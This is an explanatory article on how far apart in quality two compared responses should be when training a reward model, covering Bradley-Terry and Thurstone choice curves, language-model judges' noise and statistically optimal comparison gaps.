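# How far apart in quality two compared responses should be when learning a reward model

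## Learning a reward from pairs of responses

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that predicts which responses judges prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models in qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. A reward model learns from comparisons in which a judge (a person, a language model or another reward model) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Whoever assembles the data chooses which two responses the judge sees, and therefore how far apart in quality they are.

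Collecting comparisons is a middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, to produce more of the responses that the reward model scores highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write a good one, which gives comparisons a practical advantage over further example answers. For tone or politeness, there may be no single correct answer to write.

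Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and the dataset stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. We can't tell from this record whether the user chose that answer for the name, the caveat or the extra length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that such labels are judgments, not ground truth, because reasonable annotators disagree and some reward length or confidence even when the answer is wrong.

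A set of responses usually contains far more possible pairs than anyone can afford to label. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used ten responses per training prompt, which make 45 possible pairs. A round with 500 prompts offered 22,500 pairs, and the experimenters collected labels for between 125 and 1,000 of them. To keep costs down, they used existing reward models as judges instead of people.

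### From choices to scores

Because judges disagree, the standard model of a comparison gives a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, assigns each response *y* to a prompt *x* a quality *r(x, y)* and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the formula follows from assuming that a judge perceives each response's quality with random noise from a particular distribution. The true gap is the difference inside the brackets. It is measured in logits, the log of the odds of a choice, so a gap of 1 logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better response. The agreement rate is the probability that a judge picks the better response.

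| True gap (logits) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

The first logit raises agreement by 23 percentage points, while the step from 3 to 4 logits raises it by only 3.

Developers do not know the true qualities. They fit a reward model whose scores make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

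loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives both responses the same score, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 logits higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 logits lower. Each pair's effect on the scores is weighted by 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in those three cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in form of hard-example mining, since pairs that the model already separates confidently stop contributing. The weight is also large when the model ranks a pair correctly but the label is wrong.

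Suppose many judges label the same pair and 73% pick A. The average loss is then lowest when the model scores A about 1 logit above B, so in principle the fit recovers the size of the gap as well as its direction. In practice most pairs get one label, so the model has to pool evidence across similar pairs. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note in *Less is More* that if all the labels are consistent with one ordering, scaling every score up keeps lowering the loss, and that training needs regularisation or early stopping.

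Only differences between scores enter the formula, so only differences can be learned. Adding 100 to scores of 7 and 5 leaves the predicted choices the same, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. So when judges compare only responses to the same prompt, a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is no reason to think the first response is better. Some developers fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the average score zero.

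The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues write the simplest version as a weighted sum of features, *r = w · φ(x, y)*, where φ is the language model's internal summary of the prompt and response. Fitting *w* is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference φ(x, A) − φ(x, B). Commercial systems still use this approach. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chat model in production, describes Bradley-Terry reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One scores each response separately and guides the reinforcement learning, while a second reads both responses together as a further check.

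### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers. Left alone, this process finds responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model (normally the fine-tuned model it started as). The best policy under this combined objective has a closed form:

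π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

A predicted reward gap of *d* between two responses therefore multiplies their relative odds by e^(d/β). When β is 0.5, a gap of one logit multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by 7.4. Errors in the size of the gap, as well as errors in its sign, directly change the policy.

Reward models can also be used without further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N responses to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Sun and van der Schaar emphasise that only the order of the scores matters here. Extra samples help only to the extent that the scores track real quality. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a larger set may just give a weak scorer a confidently wrong answer to select.

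Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the separate reward model. They rearranged the closed form to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The difference can go directly into the Bradley-Terry loss, and gradient descent on the comparisons trains the language model itself. The log-ratio term, including β, is the implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, while leaving the rejected one unchanged, the implicit rewards differ by 0.23.

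### Which gap?

Papers on choosing pairs speak of "the gap" or "the margin" and mean different quantities by it.

The true gap is the difference in underlying quality between two responses. Nobody can observe it directly, so it has to be estimated from how often judges pick each response, which takes many labels for a single pair.

An outside scorer's predicted gap is the difference between the scores an already trained reward model gives the two responses. It is available before training starts and requires no human labour, so it is often used to filter data. The predicted gap of the model in training is the difference between that model's current scores, or between its implicit rewards in DPO. This gap changes with every update. In DPO it starts at zero for every pair because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model.

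An outside reward model and the language model's implicit reward can give very different quality gaps for the same pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an outside model scored one answer 6.2 points above the other, while the implicit reward scored it 5.5 points below. The answer that the outside model favoured was incorrect. Deng and colleagues plotted both gaps for UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found only a weak correlation, with some pairs strongly positive on one measure and strongly negative on the other. Outside reward models also disagree with each other. When Deng and colleagues took pairs with a wide gap according to one strong reward model, a second model of similar standing rated many of them as ambiguous.

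A recommendation to choose pairs with wide gaps needs to specify how the gap is measured. Huang and colleagues cite earlier successes both with pairs that an outside scorer separates widely and with pairs that the policy's implicit reward barely separates. One rule often selects a pair that the other rejects, but the results are compatible because the rules use different measures. The units can also differ, since Huang and colleagues include the factor β in the implicit reward and Deng and colleagues leave it out. A gap of 6.2 points from an outside scorer equals 6.2 logits only if the scorer's points match observed choice rates.

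Difference in content is a fourth quantity, separate from the quality gap. Two replies can share no sentence and be equally good, or they can differ only in one wrong date that makes one of them useless. In the weighted-sum model, the content difference is the vector φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), and the quality gap is the dot product of that vector with *w*.

### One prompt, three opponents

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The good response suggests a polite apology, a brief explanation and a new deadline, with a draft to copy. The choice is which other response to show the judge next to it.

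The polite draft could be compared with another that is slightly stiffer in tone. If the true gap is 0.2 logits, judges prefer the better draft 55% of the time, so a single label for this near tie is close to a coin toss. The draft could instead be compared with the poor answer that Zeng and colleagues supply, which tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. At a gap of 2 logits, about one judge in eight would still choose the poor answer. If the draft were compared with a string of random characters, at a gap of 8 logits, about three judges in ten thousand would get the label wrong, but the label would show only that words are better than random characters.

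The near tie is useful because it concerns the kind of distinction a good policy will eventually have to make. The rude answer gives a fairly reliable label about something worth learning, and the gibberish gives a label that hardly anyone could dispute. Researchers disagree about which gap is best. Shen and colleagues favour moderate gaps, comparing a very wide one to a match between a chess champion and a novice, which reveals little about either player. Deng and colleagues argue for wide gaps because noise in the labels then does less damage.

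### How to tell whether a choice of pairs worked

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) separates the question of what reward a set of comparisons produces from the question of whether that reward is good. Researchers judge how good a reward is by several measures, and a way of choosing pairs can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labelled better. It depends heavily on how far apart in quality the two responses in each test pair are. On pairs 0.5 logits apart, even a perfect scorer matches only 62% of single labels, but when one response is gibberish, almost any scorer gets nearly every pair right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench partly because it sets one correct response against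 three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it.

Rank correlation measures how closely the new reward model's ordering of many responses matches a trusted ordering. Shen and colleagues generated 500 responses for each test prompt and took the trusted ordering from an existing strong reward model. They also used these responses to compute the best-of-N reward, which is the strong model's score for the response that the new model ranked first. Ranking bad responses in the wrong order lowers the rank correlation but may not affect the best-of-N reward.

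Calibration is the match between predicted and observed preference rates. Doubling every score leaves accuracy, rank correlation and the best-of-N pick unchanged, but raises a predicted 73% to 88%. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as halving β. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that preference models with between 100 million and 10 billion parameters were roughly calibrated. Malik and colleagues test a related property with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should leave a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between two right answers, such as "red" and "green".

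Developers care most about the quality of the trained policy, which they measure by benchmark scores or by how often judges prefer its responses to another model's. It is also the measure least tied to the others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and results from using it to pick the best of 16 samples. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very poor ones gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of much the same quality. Results were markedly worse when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. For instance, this happened when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model. A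 better choice of pairs can therefore raise a reward model's accuracy by several points without improving the policy.

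## How the chance of a correct choice grows with the gap

The Bradley-Terry agreement rates depend on an assumption about how judges make mistakes. Psychologists studied such mistakes long before language models existed. They began with sensations such as weight, because the experimenter knows which of two weights is heavier.

### From weights to a choice curve

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that people could just tell a 40-gram weight from a 41-gram one, but needed 82 grams to notice a difference from 80. The smallest noticeable increase was about one fortieth of the weight, whatever the weight. Weber's law generalises this to say that the just noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting amount.

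Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), used Weber's law to build a scale of sensation. He assumed that a very small increase in a stimulus *I* adds an amount of sensation proportional to the relative increase, d*I*/*I*. Adding up these small steps gives

S = k log(I / I₀),

where S is the strength of the sensation, I₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can feel and k sets the unit. On this scale the step from 40 to 80 grams is as large as the step from 80 to 160, and with Weber's fraction each contains about 28 just noticeable differences. Fechner knew that Weber's law has exceptions. He argued that an experimenter could still find out how much sensation each increase adds, and sum the results.

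The name "just noticeable difference" suggests a threshold below which people can only guess. Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), tested this on themselves. A balance pressed on the subject's finger, and the operator either increased the pressure and then reduced it, or did the reverse. The change was between 0.5% and 6% of the main load. A shuffled pack of cards decided the order on each trial. The subject had to name the order and rate his confidence from 0 to 3.

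Peirce rated his confidence as 0 in 706 of 1,125 trials, meaning that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all. He was right in 62% of those, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Errors fell smoothly as the difference in pressure grew, and Peirce and Jastrow concluded that there was no threshold. With only two subjects and no change smaller than 0.5%, their experiment cannot rule out a very low threshold. Still, people can discriminate between things that feel identical to them, so labels on near ties can carry information even when judges feel they are guessing. Letting judges declare a tie would lose some of that information.

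Peirce and Jastrow proposed measuring sensitivity by the difference at which a person errs one time in four. The just noticeable difference is usually defined this way, and in a task with two options, 75% correct is halfway between guessing and perfection. As the gap grows, the chance of a correct choice rises from 50% for identical items, steeply at first, and then flattens as it approaches 100%. Peirce and Jastrow also found that average confidence was roughly proportional to the log odds of being right, which is the gap in logits.

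### Thurstone's law

Peirce could check his answers against a balance, but no instrument measures the quality of handwriting or essays. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), showed how to place such items on a scale using only people's choices between them.

Thurstone began from the fact that the same judge, shown the same pair twice, does not always choose the same way. An item must therefore make a somewhat different impression of quality each time the judge sees it. He spaced his scale so that the impressions of any one item follow a normal distribution. Each time, the judge picks the item that makes the better impression.

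Let the impressions of items *i* and *j* have means μ_i and μ_j, standard deviations s_i and s_j, and correlation r. The difference between two such impressions also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μ_i − μ_j, and its standard deviation is the square root in the formula below. Item *i* wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j² − 2 r s_i s_j)),

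where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The means are the items' true qualities, and the gap between them is the numerator. The standard deviations describe how ambiguous each item is. The correlation describes how far the two impressions rise and fall together, for instance because a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both.

Suppose the mean impressions of two items are 1 unit apart, both standard deviations are 1, and the impressions are uncorrelated. The better item is then chosen 76% of the time. If the standard deviation for the worse item is 2 instead, the better item is chosen 67% of the time, although the gap in quality is the same.

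Two pairs can also have the same agreement rate but different gaps in quality. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

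The full law has too many unknowns to be practical, since every pair could have its own correlation. Even with one correlation for all pairs, an experimenter needs at least five items, which give ten observed proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. Case I is the full law for one judge who compares each pair many times, and Case II extends it to a group whose members judge each pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case IV adds that the standard deviations are similar, and Case V that they are equal. With the standard deviation of one item as the unit, Case V reduces to

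μ_i − μ_j = √2 · z_ij,

where z_ij is the value at which Φ equals the observed proportion.

Thurstone thought Case V acceptable for rough work, such as an existing scale for the quality of English compositions, but expected Case IV to be more useful. Reward modelling instead uses the standard Bradley-Terry model, which, like Case V, assumes the same amount of noise for every response, whether it is ambiguous or clear.

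### From choice proportions to scale values

Suppose 100 judges compare each pair of three replies to the student who has to answer a professor about a late assignment: a polite draft (A), a stiffer one (B) and a rude one (C). A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. To find the scale values under Case V, we convert each proportion to its z value, average each reply's z values (counting its comparison with itself as zero) and multiply by √2. Only the differences between scale values matter, so we can shift all three to put C at zero.

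| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average z | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% (z = 0.25) | 90% (z = 1.28) | 0.51 | 1.72 |
| B | 40% (z = −0.25) | – | 80% (z = 0.84) | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| C | 10% (z = −1.28) | 20% (z = −0.84) | – | −0.71 | 0 |

Draft A is 0.45 standard deviations above draft B, and B is 1.28 above the rude reply, C. With these gaps, the formula gives 62% for A over B, 82% for B over C and 89% for A over C, against observed rates of 60%, 80% and 90%. The misfit is a check on the model because two gaps have to fit three rates. They would not fit if, say, judges compared A and B on tone but B and C on honesty.

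Thurstone ran this check on national and racial prejudice in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928). He asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs from a list of 21. The proportions calculated from the 21 scale values differed from the observed ones by an average of 3 percentage points. When the students answered some pairs twice, the two results differed by 2 points, so the students' inconsistency explains much of the misfit. Thurstone checked the values against the same answers he had used to fit them, which somewhat overstates how well the model fits, but reproducing 210 proportions this closely with 20 free numbers is still good evidence for Case V.

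The fit was worst for comparisons involving Jews, with an error of 6 points. About 15% of the students were Jewish, and Thurstone suspected that the rest were hostile enough to widen the distribution of attitudes or even give it two peaks. Reward-model data could have the same problem wherever judges split into groups with opposing preferences.

Thurstone also left out proportions above 97% or below 3%, because they were too unreliable to convert into distances. If every judge prefers the same item, the z value is infinite. He instead placed the items at the extremes by adding up the gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

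### The logistic counterpart

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same setup with a different kind of noise. Each impression is still the true quality plus independent noise, but the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random values. The chance that Gumbel noise falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

Let d be the true gap between A and B. If the noise in the impression of A is t, then A wins whenever the noise in the impression of B is below t + d. Averaging over all values of t gives

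P(A beats B) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) exp(−e^(−(t + d))) dt.

Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The noise in a single impression has a standard deviation of π/√6, or about 1.28 logits.

The 75% threshold lets us convert between the two scales. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the just noticeable difference is ln 3, or about 1.10 logits. In Thurstone's model, Φ(z) = 0.75 at z = 0.67, so the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. Under Case V, that standard deviation is √2 times the standard deviation of a single impression, so the threshold is about 0.95 standard deviations of a single impression. A gap reported "in standard deviations" could use either unit, and the first is 41% larger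 than the second.

With the curves matched at 75%, they compare as follows.

| Gap in just noticeable differences | Logits | Standard deviations of one item | Bradley-Terry agreement | Thurstone agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 4.39 | 3.82 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
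| 5 | 5.49 | 4.77 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

The agreement rates never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points. In the email example, both models predict from the first two results that A will beat C 86% of the time.

At wide gaps, though, the models give different chances that the worse response wins. At 5 just noticeable differences, it wins one comparison in 244 under the Bradley-Terry model and about one in 2,700 under Thurstone's. The same agreement rate also implies a different gap under each model. A rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.2 just noticeable differences under the Bradley-Terry model and 3.4 under Thurstone's. At 99.9%, the gaps are 6.3 and 4.6.

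Developers can hardly tell from ordinary preference data which curve is right. At a gap of 4 just noticeable differences, labelers would pick the worse response about once in 100 labels under the Bradley-Terry model and probably never under Thurstone's, and a few careless clicks would hide the difference. Developers use Bradley-Terry's logistic curve largely because its formula is simple. When a reward model scores two responses 6 logits apart, the exact size of that gap depends a lot on the assumed curve.

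### The judge's noise as the unit

Unlike a weight difference in grams, a gap measured in logits or in Thurstone's standard deviations depends on the judge, because both units express the gap as a multiple of the judge's own noise. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit "frankly subjective" and considered its independence from any physical measurement the main feature of his law of comparative judgment.

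Suppose an expert picks the better of two medical answers 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 logits. A hurried crowd worker who sees the same difference in quality, but whose judgments are twice as noisy, picks it 75% of the time, which corresponds to half that gap, or 1.1 logits. If half the labels come from each kind of judge, 82.5% of the labels are correct on average, which corresponds to a gap of 1.55 logits.

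If a developer replaced these crowd workers with experts, the reward model's scores would be twice as spread out, and the developer would have to double the penalty coefficient β to get the same policy. A rule such as "keep pairs at least 2 logits apart" also selects different pairs depending on who the judges are.

When many people each judge a pair once, disagreement between them also counts as noise. Thurstone found that his 21 nationalities spanned nearly six standard deviations, and suggested that a group for which they spanned only three would be more tolerant. But a split near 50% can mean either that nobody has a strong preference or that two camps have strong, opposite preferences. Pooled labels look the same in both cases, so a pair that nearly ties for the group may be an easy choice for every member.

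Case V and Bradley-Terry both assume equal noise, so the just noticeable difference is by definition the same size all along the scale. With either model, we therefore cannot use choices alone to test for a Weber's law of text quality, in which judges become less sensitive to a given improvement as responses get better.

A proper test needs something countable, like the grams in Weber's experiment. An experimenter could plant factual errors in otherwise identical answers. If Weber's law held for the number of errors, judges would tell 10 errors from 20 as reliably as 1 from 2, but would find it much harder to tell 10 from 11. The result might still not extend to tone or clarity. Without such measurements, there is no basis for assuming any Weber fraction for text, including the one fortieth Weber found for weights.

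### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge has its own noise level. The closest thing to a measurement of it is in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026). Test designers use item response theory, a branch of statistics, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues applied it to seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen3. They had the models rate news summaries, dialogue turns, chatbot replies and generated images on fixed scales, and compared the results with human ratings.

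Each model rated every item under four versions of the instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The statistical model gives the chance of a rating of at least k as

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))),

where θ is the item's quality as that judge perceives it, β_k is the cut-off for rating k and α describes how sharply the judge discriminates. The derivation resembles Thurstone's, with a noisy impression of quality behind each rating. A rating compares one impression with a fixed cut-off, however, whereas a choice compares two impressions. An α estimated from ratings therefore does not convert directly into a gap in logits between two responses.

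Choi and colleagues defined a judge's range as the median θ of the items it gave the top rating minus the median θ of the items it gave the bottom rating. To compare models with people, they divided the model's range by the human range, so a ratio of 2 means that the model's range is twice as wide.

| Material | Quality rated | Ratio across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (HelpSteer-2) | Helpfulness | 1.58–1.86 |
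| | Correctness | 1.46–1.77 |
| | Coherence | 1.03–1.48 |
| | Verbosity | 0.99–1.46 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | Relevance | 0.96–1.55 |
| | Fluency | 1.33–2.29 |
| Dialogue turns (TopicalChat) | Naturalness | 1.71–3.19 |

Of the 98 ratios for text, only three were below 1, and those were 0.96 or higher. For one measure of image quality, the ratio reached 4.40. Larger models did not consistently match people more closely. Choi and colleagues conclude that model judges generally spread quality differences more widely than people do, and suggest rescaling the models' scores on text tasks.

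A wider spread does not mean that the models discriminate better. The analysis anchors every judge's θ scale to a standard normal distribution, so distances are measured relative to the spread of quality among the items, not the judge's noise. The ratio also depends on how often a judge gives extreme ratings. Suppose people give the top rating to the best 20% of items and the bottom rating to the worst 20%. The medians of those groups are 2.56 standard deviations apart. If a model ranked the items in the same order but gave the extreme ratings only to the best and worst 5%, the medians would be 3.92 apart, a ratio of 1.5 with no difference in discrimination. This may explain some of the reported ratios. The correlation between model and human ratings on text was only 0.2 to 0.5, so the models also ordered many items differently.

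Another of the study's measures, marginal reliability, is more closely related to the noise that sets the gap in logits. It is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, it ranged from 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67. By this measure, some models are much noisier judges than others, although a model can be perfectly consistent and still favour the wrong answers.

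Choi and colleagues leave pairwise judgments to future work, so their results include no choice curve for a language model. They also ran the models at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model give the same output every time. With the same instructions, such a judge's agreement rate on any one pair is either 0% or 100%, regardless of the gap. A smooth choice curve appears only when the experimenter varies the wording or the order of the responses, or averages over many pairs with similar gaps.

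## How much one comparison tells at each gap

A choice curve gives the chance of each label at a given gap. To plan a dataset, a developer also needs Fisher information, which measures how much each label narrows down what the reward model has to learn. The gap that maximizes Fisher information depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For Bradley-Terry choices, it can be zero, 1.54 logits, 2.40 logits or as wide as possible.

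### The gap between two particular responses

Let Y be 1 if the judge picks response A and 0 if the judge picks B. If the true gap is d, then A wins with probability p = σ(d), and the log-probability of the label is

Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to d measures how strongly the label favours a slightly larger or smaller gap. The logistic function has derivative p(1 − p), and with that the slope simplifies to Y − p. It averages zero over the two possible labels. Fisher information is its variance:

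I(d) = p(1 − p).

Information is highest at a tie, where it equals 0.25, even though labels are also noisiest there. In *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, Atkinson and Woods (2015) give a general formula for information, the squared slope of the choice curve divided by the variance of the label. Widening the gap by 0.1 logits raises the agreement rate by 2.5 percentage points at a tie, but by less than 0.2 points at 4 logits. The variance also shrinks as the gap grows, but the squared slope shrinks faster, so information falls.

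With n independent labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). A hundred labels give a standard error of 0.20 logits at a tie, 0.36 at a gap of 2.4 and 0.75 at a gap of 4. Reducing the standard error to 0.20 at a gap of 4 would take about 1,400 labels. At a gap of 6, the formula is no longer useful with 100 labels, because there is a 78% chance that all 100 judges pick the better response, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. Thurstone left out proportions above 97% for much the same reason.

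### The weight of a feature

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so it needs to learn what makes responses better in general. Suppose each factual error lowers a reply's quality by *w* logits, and one reply has *x* fewer errors than the other. The gap is then *wx*. Changing *w* by a small amount changes the gap by *x* times as much, so the slope becomes x(Y − p) and the information about *w* is

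I(w) = x² p(1 − p).

If *w* is 1, the difference in errors equals the gap in logits, and the two kinds of information compare as follows.

| Gap (logits) | Agreement rate | Information about this pair's gap, p(1 − p) | Information about the weight, x² p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.149 | 0.336 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
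| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

Two replies with the same number of errors teach the model nothing about the cost of an error, since judges would split evenly whatever that cost was. A very large difference in errors teaches it little because the outcome is almost certain. To find the peak, take the logarithm of x² p(1 − p) and set its slope to zero. The slope of log p(1 − p) is −tanh(x/2), which gives

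2/x = tanh(x/2).

A comparison is most informative about the weight when the gap is 2.40 logits, where the agreement rate is 92%. Any gap between 2 and 3 logits gives at least 92% of the maximum information. A gap of 0.5 logits gives only 13%, so learning the weight equally well from such pairs would take more than seven times as many labels. Even pairs 6 logits apart give more, at 20%.

If each error lowers a reply's score by *w* logits, the most informative comparison is between replies that differ by 2.40/*w* errors. This gives a gap of 2.40 logits for any value of *w*. When each error lowers the score by half a logit, the replies should differ by about five errors.

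### A weight and an order bias together

Judges may also favour whichever response they see first. Let *b* be the size of this bias in logits and *x* the feature difference, first response minus second. The first response then wins with probability σ(b + wx). If the better response always comes first, we cannot tell from the labels whether a high rate of choosing it reflects the bias *b* or the weight *w*.

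When an experiment has two unknowns, their information forms a matrix. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, give it for this model. Summed over all the pairs, it is

| | b | w |
|---|---|---|
| **b** | Σ p(1 − p) | Σ x p(1 − p) |
| **w** | Σ x p(1 − p) | Σ x² p(1 − p) |

The diagonal holds the two quantities from the table above. The other two entries measure how much the effects of the bias and the weight on the labels overlap. A set of pairs is D-optimal if it maximises the determinant of this matrix. For large samples, that minimises the area of the joint confidence region for the two unknowns.

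If the bias is close to zero and half the pairs show the better response first, the off-diagonal sums cancel. The determinant per label is then [x p(1 − p)]², again with *w* set to 1, and its peak satisfies

1/x = tanh(x/2).

The best gap for estimating the bias and the weight together is 1.54 logits, where the agreement rate is 82%. A tie is best for estimating the bias alone, and a gap of 2.40 logits is best for the weight alone. A label at 1.54 logits gives 58% of the maximum information about the bias and 79% of the maximum about the weight.

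This is a standard result in the statistics of drug doses, where *x* is the dose and the outcome is whether an animal survives. *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (Cui, 2022) derives the equation and proves that the two doses should get equal numbers of animals. Ford, Torsney and Wu conjectured in 1992 which two points are D-optimal for a wide class of response curves, including when the experimenter can use only a limited range of doses. *D-Optimal Designs for Binary and Weighted Linear Regression Models* (Gündüz and Torsney, 2023) proved the conjecture for curves that include the logistic. The result also applies when a developer's candidate responses are all less than 1.54 logits apart. The developer should then use the widest available pairs and show them in both orders.

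*Support Points of Locally Optimal Designs for Nonlinear Models with Two Parameters* (Yang and Stufken, 2009) proves that a developer never needs to mix near ties with wide gaps under either the logistic or the normal curve. If the available range is the same in both orders, a single gap shown in both orders can always match or beat the mixture. For example, suppose half the labels go to ties and half to pairs 4 logits apart. Using them all on pairs 1.66 logits apart gives the same information about the bias and 2.6 times as much about the weight.

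The optimum depends on the choice curve. Under Thurstone's model, Cui's D-optimal gap is 1.14 standard deviations of the difference between two impressions, which corresponds to 87% agreement. This gap is 1.7 just noticeable differences, compared with 1.4 under Bradley-Terry. For the weight alone, the best agreement rate is 94% under Thurstone's model and 92% under Bradley-Terry. Ordinary preference data can hardly distinguish the two curves, so two decimal places overstate how precisely these optima are known.

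### Choosing a gap without knowing the weights

To pick pairs 1.54 logits apart, a developer must already know the weight that the labels are meant to estimate. Khuri and colleagues call this the design dependence problem and consider it largely unresolved. Developers usually start with a guess, so it matters how much information they lose if the guess is bad.

Atkinson and Woods calculate the cost as an efficiency, where 50% means that the experiment needs twice as many observations as the best one.

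| Actual gap, relative to the best gap of 1.54 logits | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 42% |
| Half | 75% |
| The same | 100% |
| Twice | 58% |
| Four times | 6% |

Pairs that are too wide lose more information than pairs that are too narrow by the same factor, and the difference becomes severe at a factor of four. This is also true when a developer wants only the weight, for which the best gap is 2.40 logits. Pairs at half that gap give 58% as much information as pairs at the best gap, while pairs at twice that gap give 42%. A developer who is unsure of the scale should therefore lean towards narrower pairs.

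Changing judges can cause such an error. If a developer picks pairs 1.54 logits apart for crowd workers and then hires experts whose judgments are half as noisy, the gaps double to 3.09 logits and efficiency falls to 58%.

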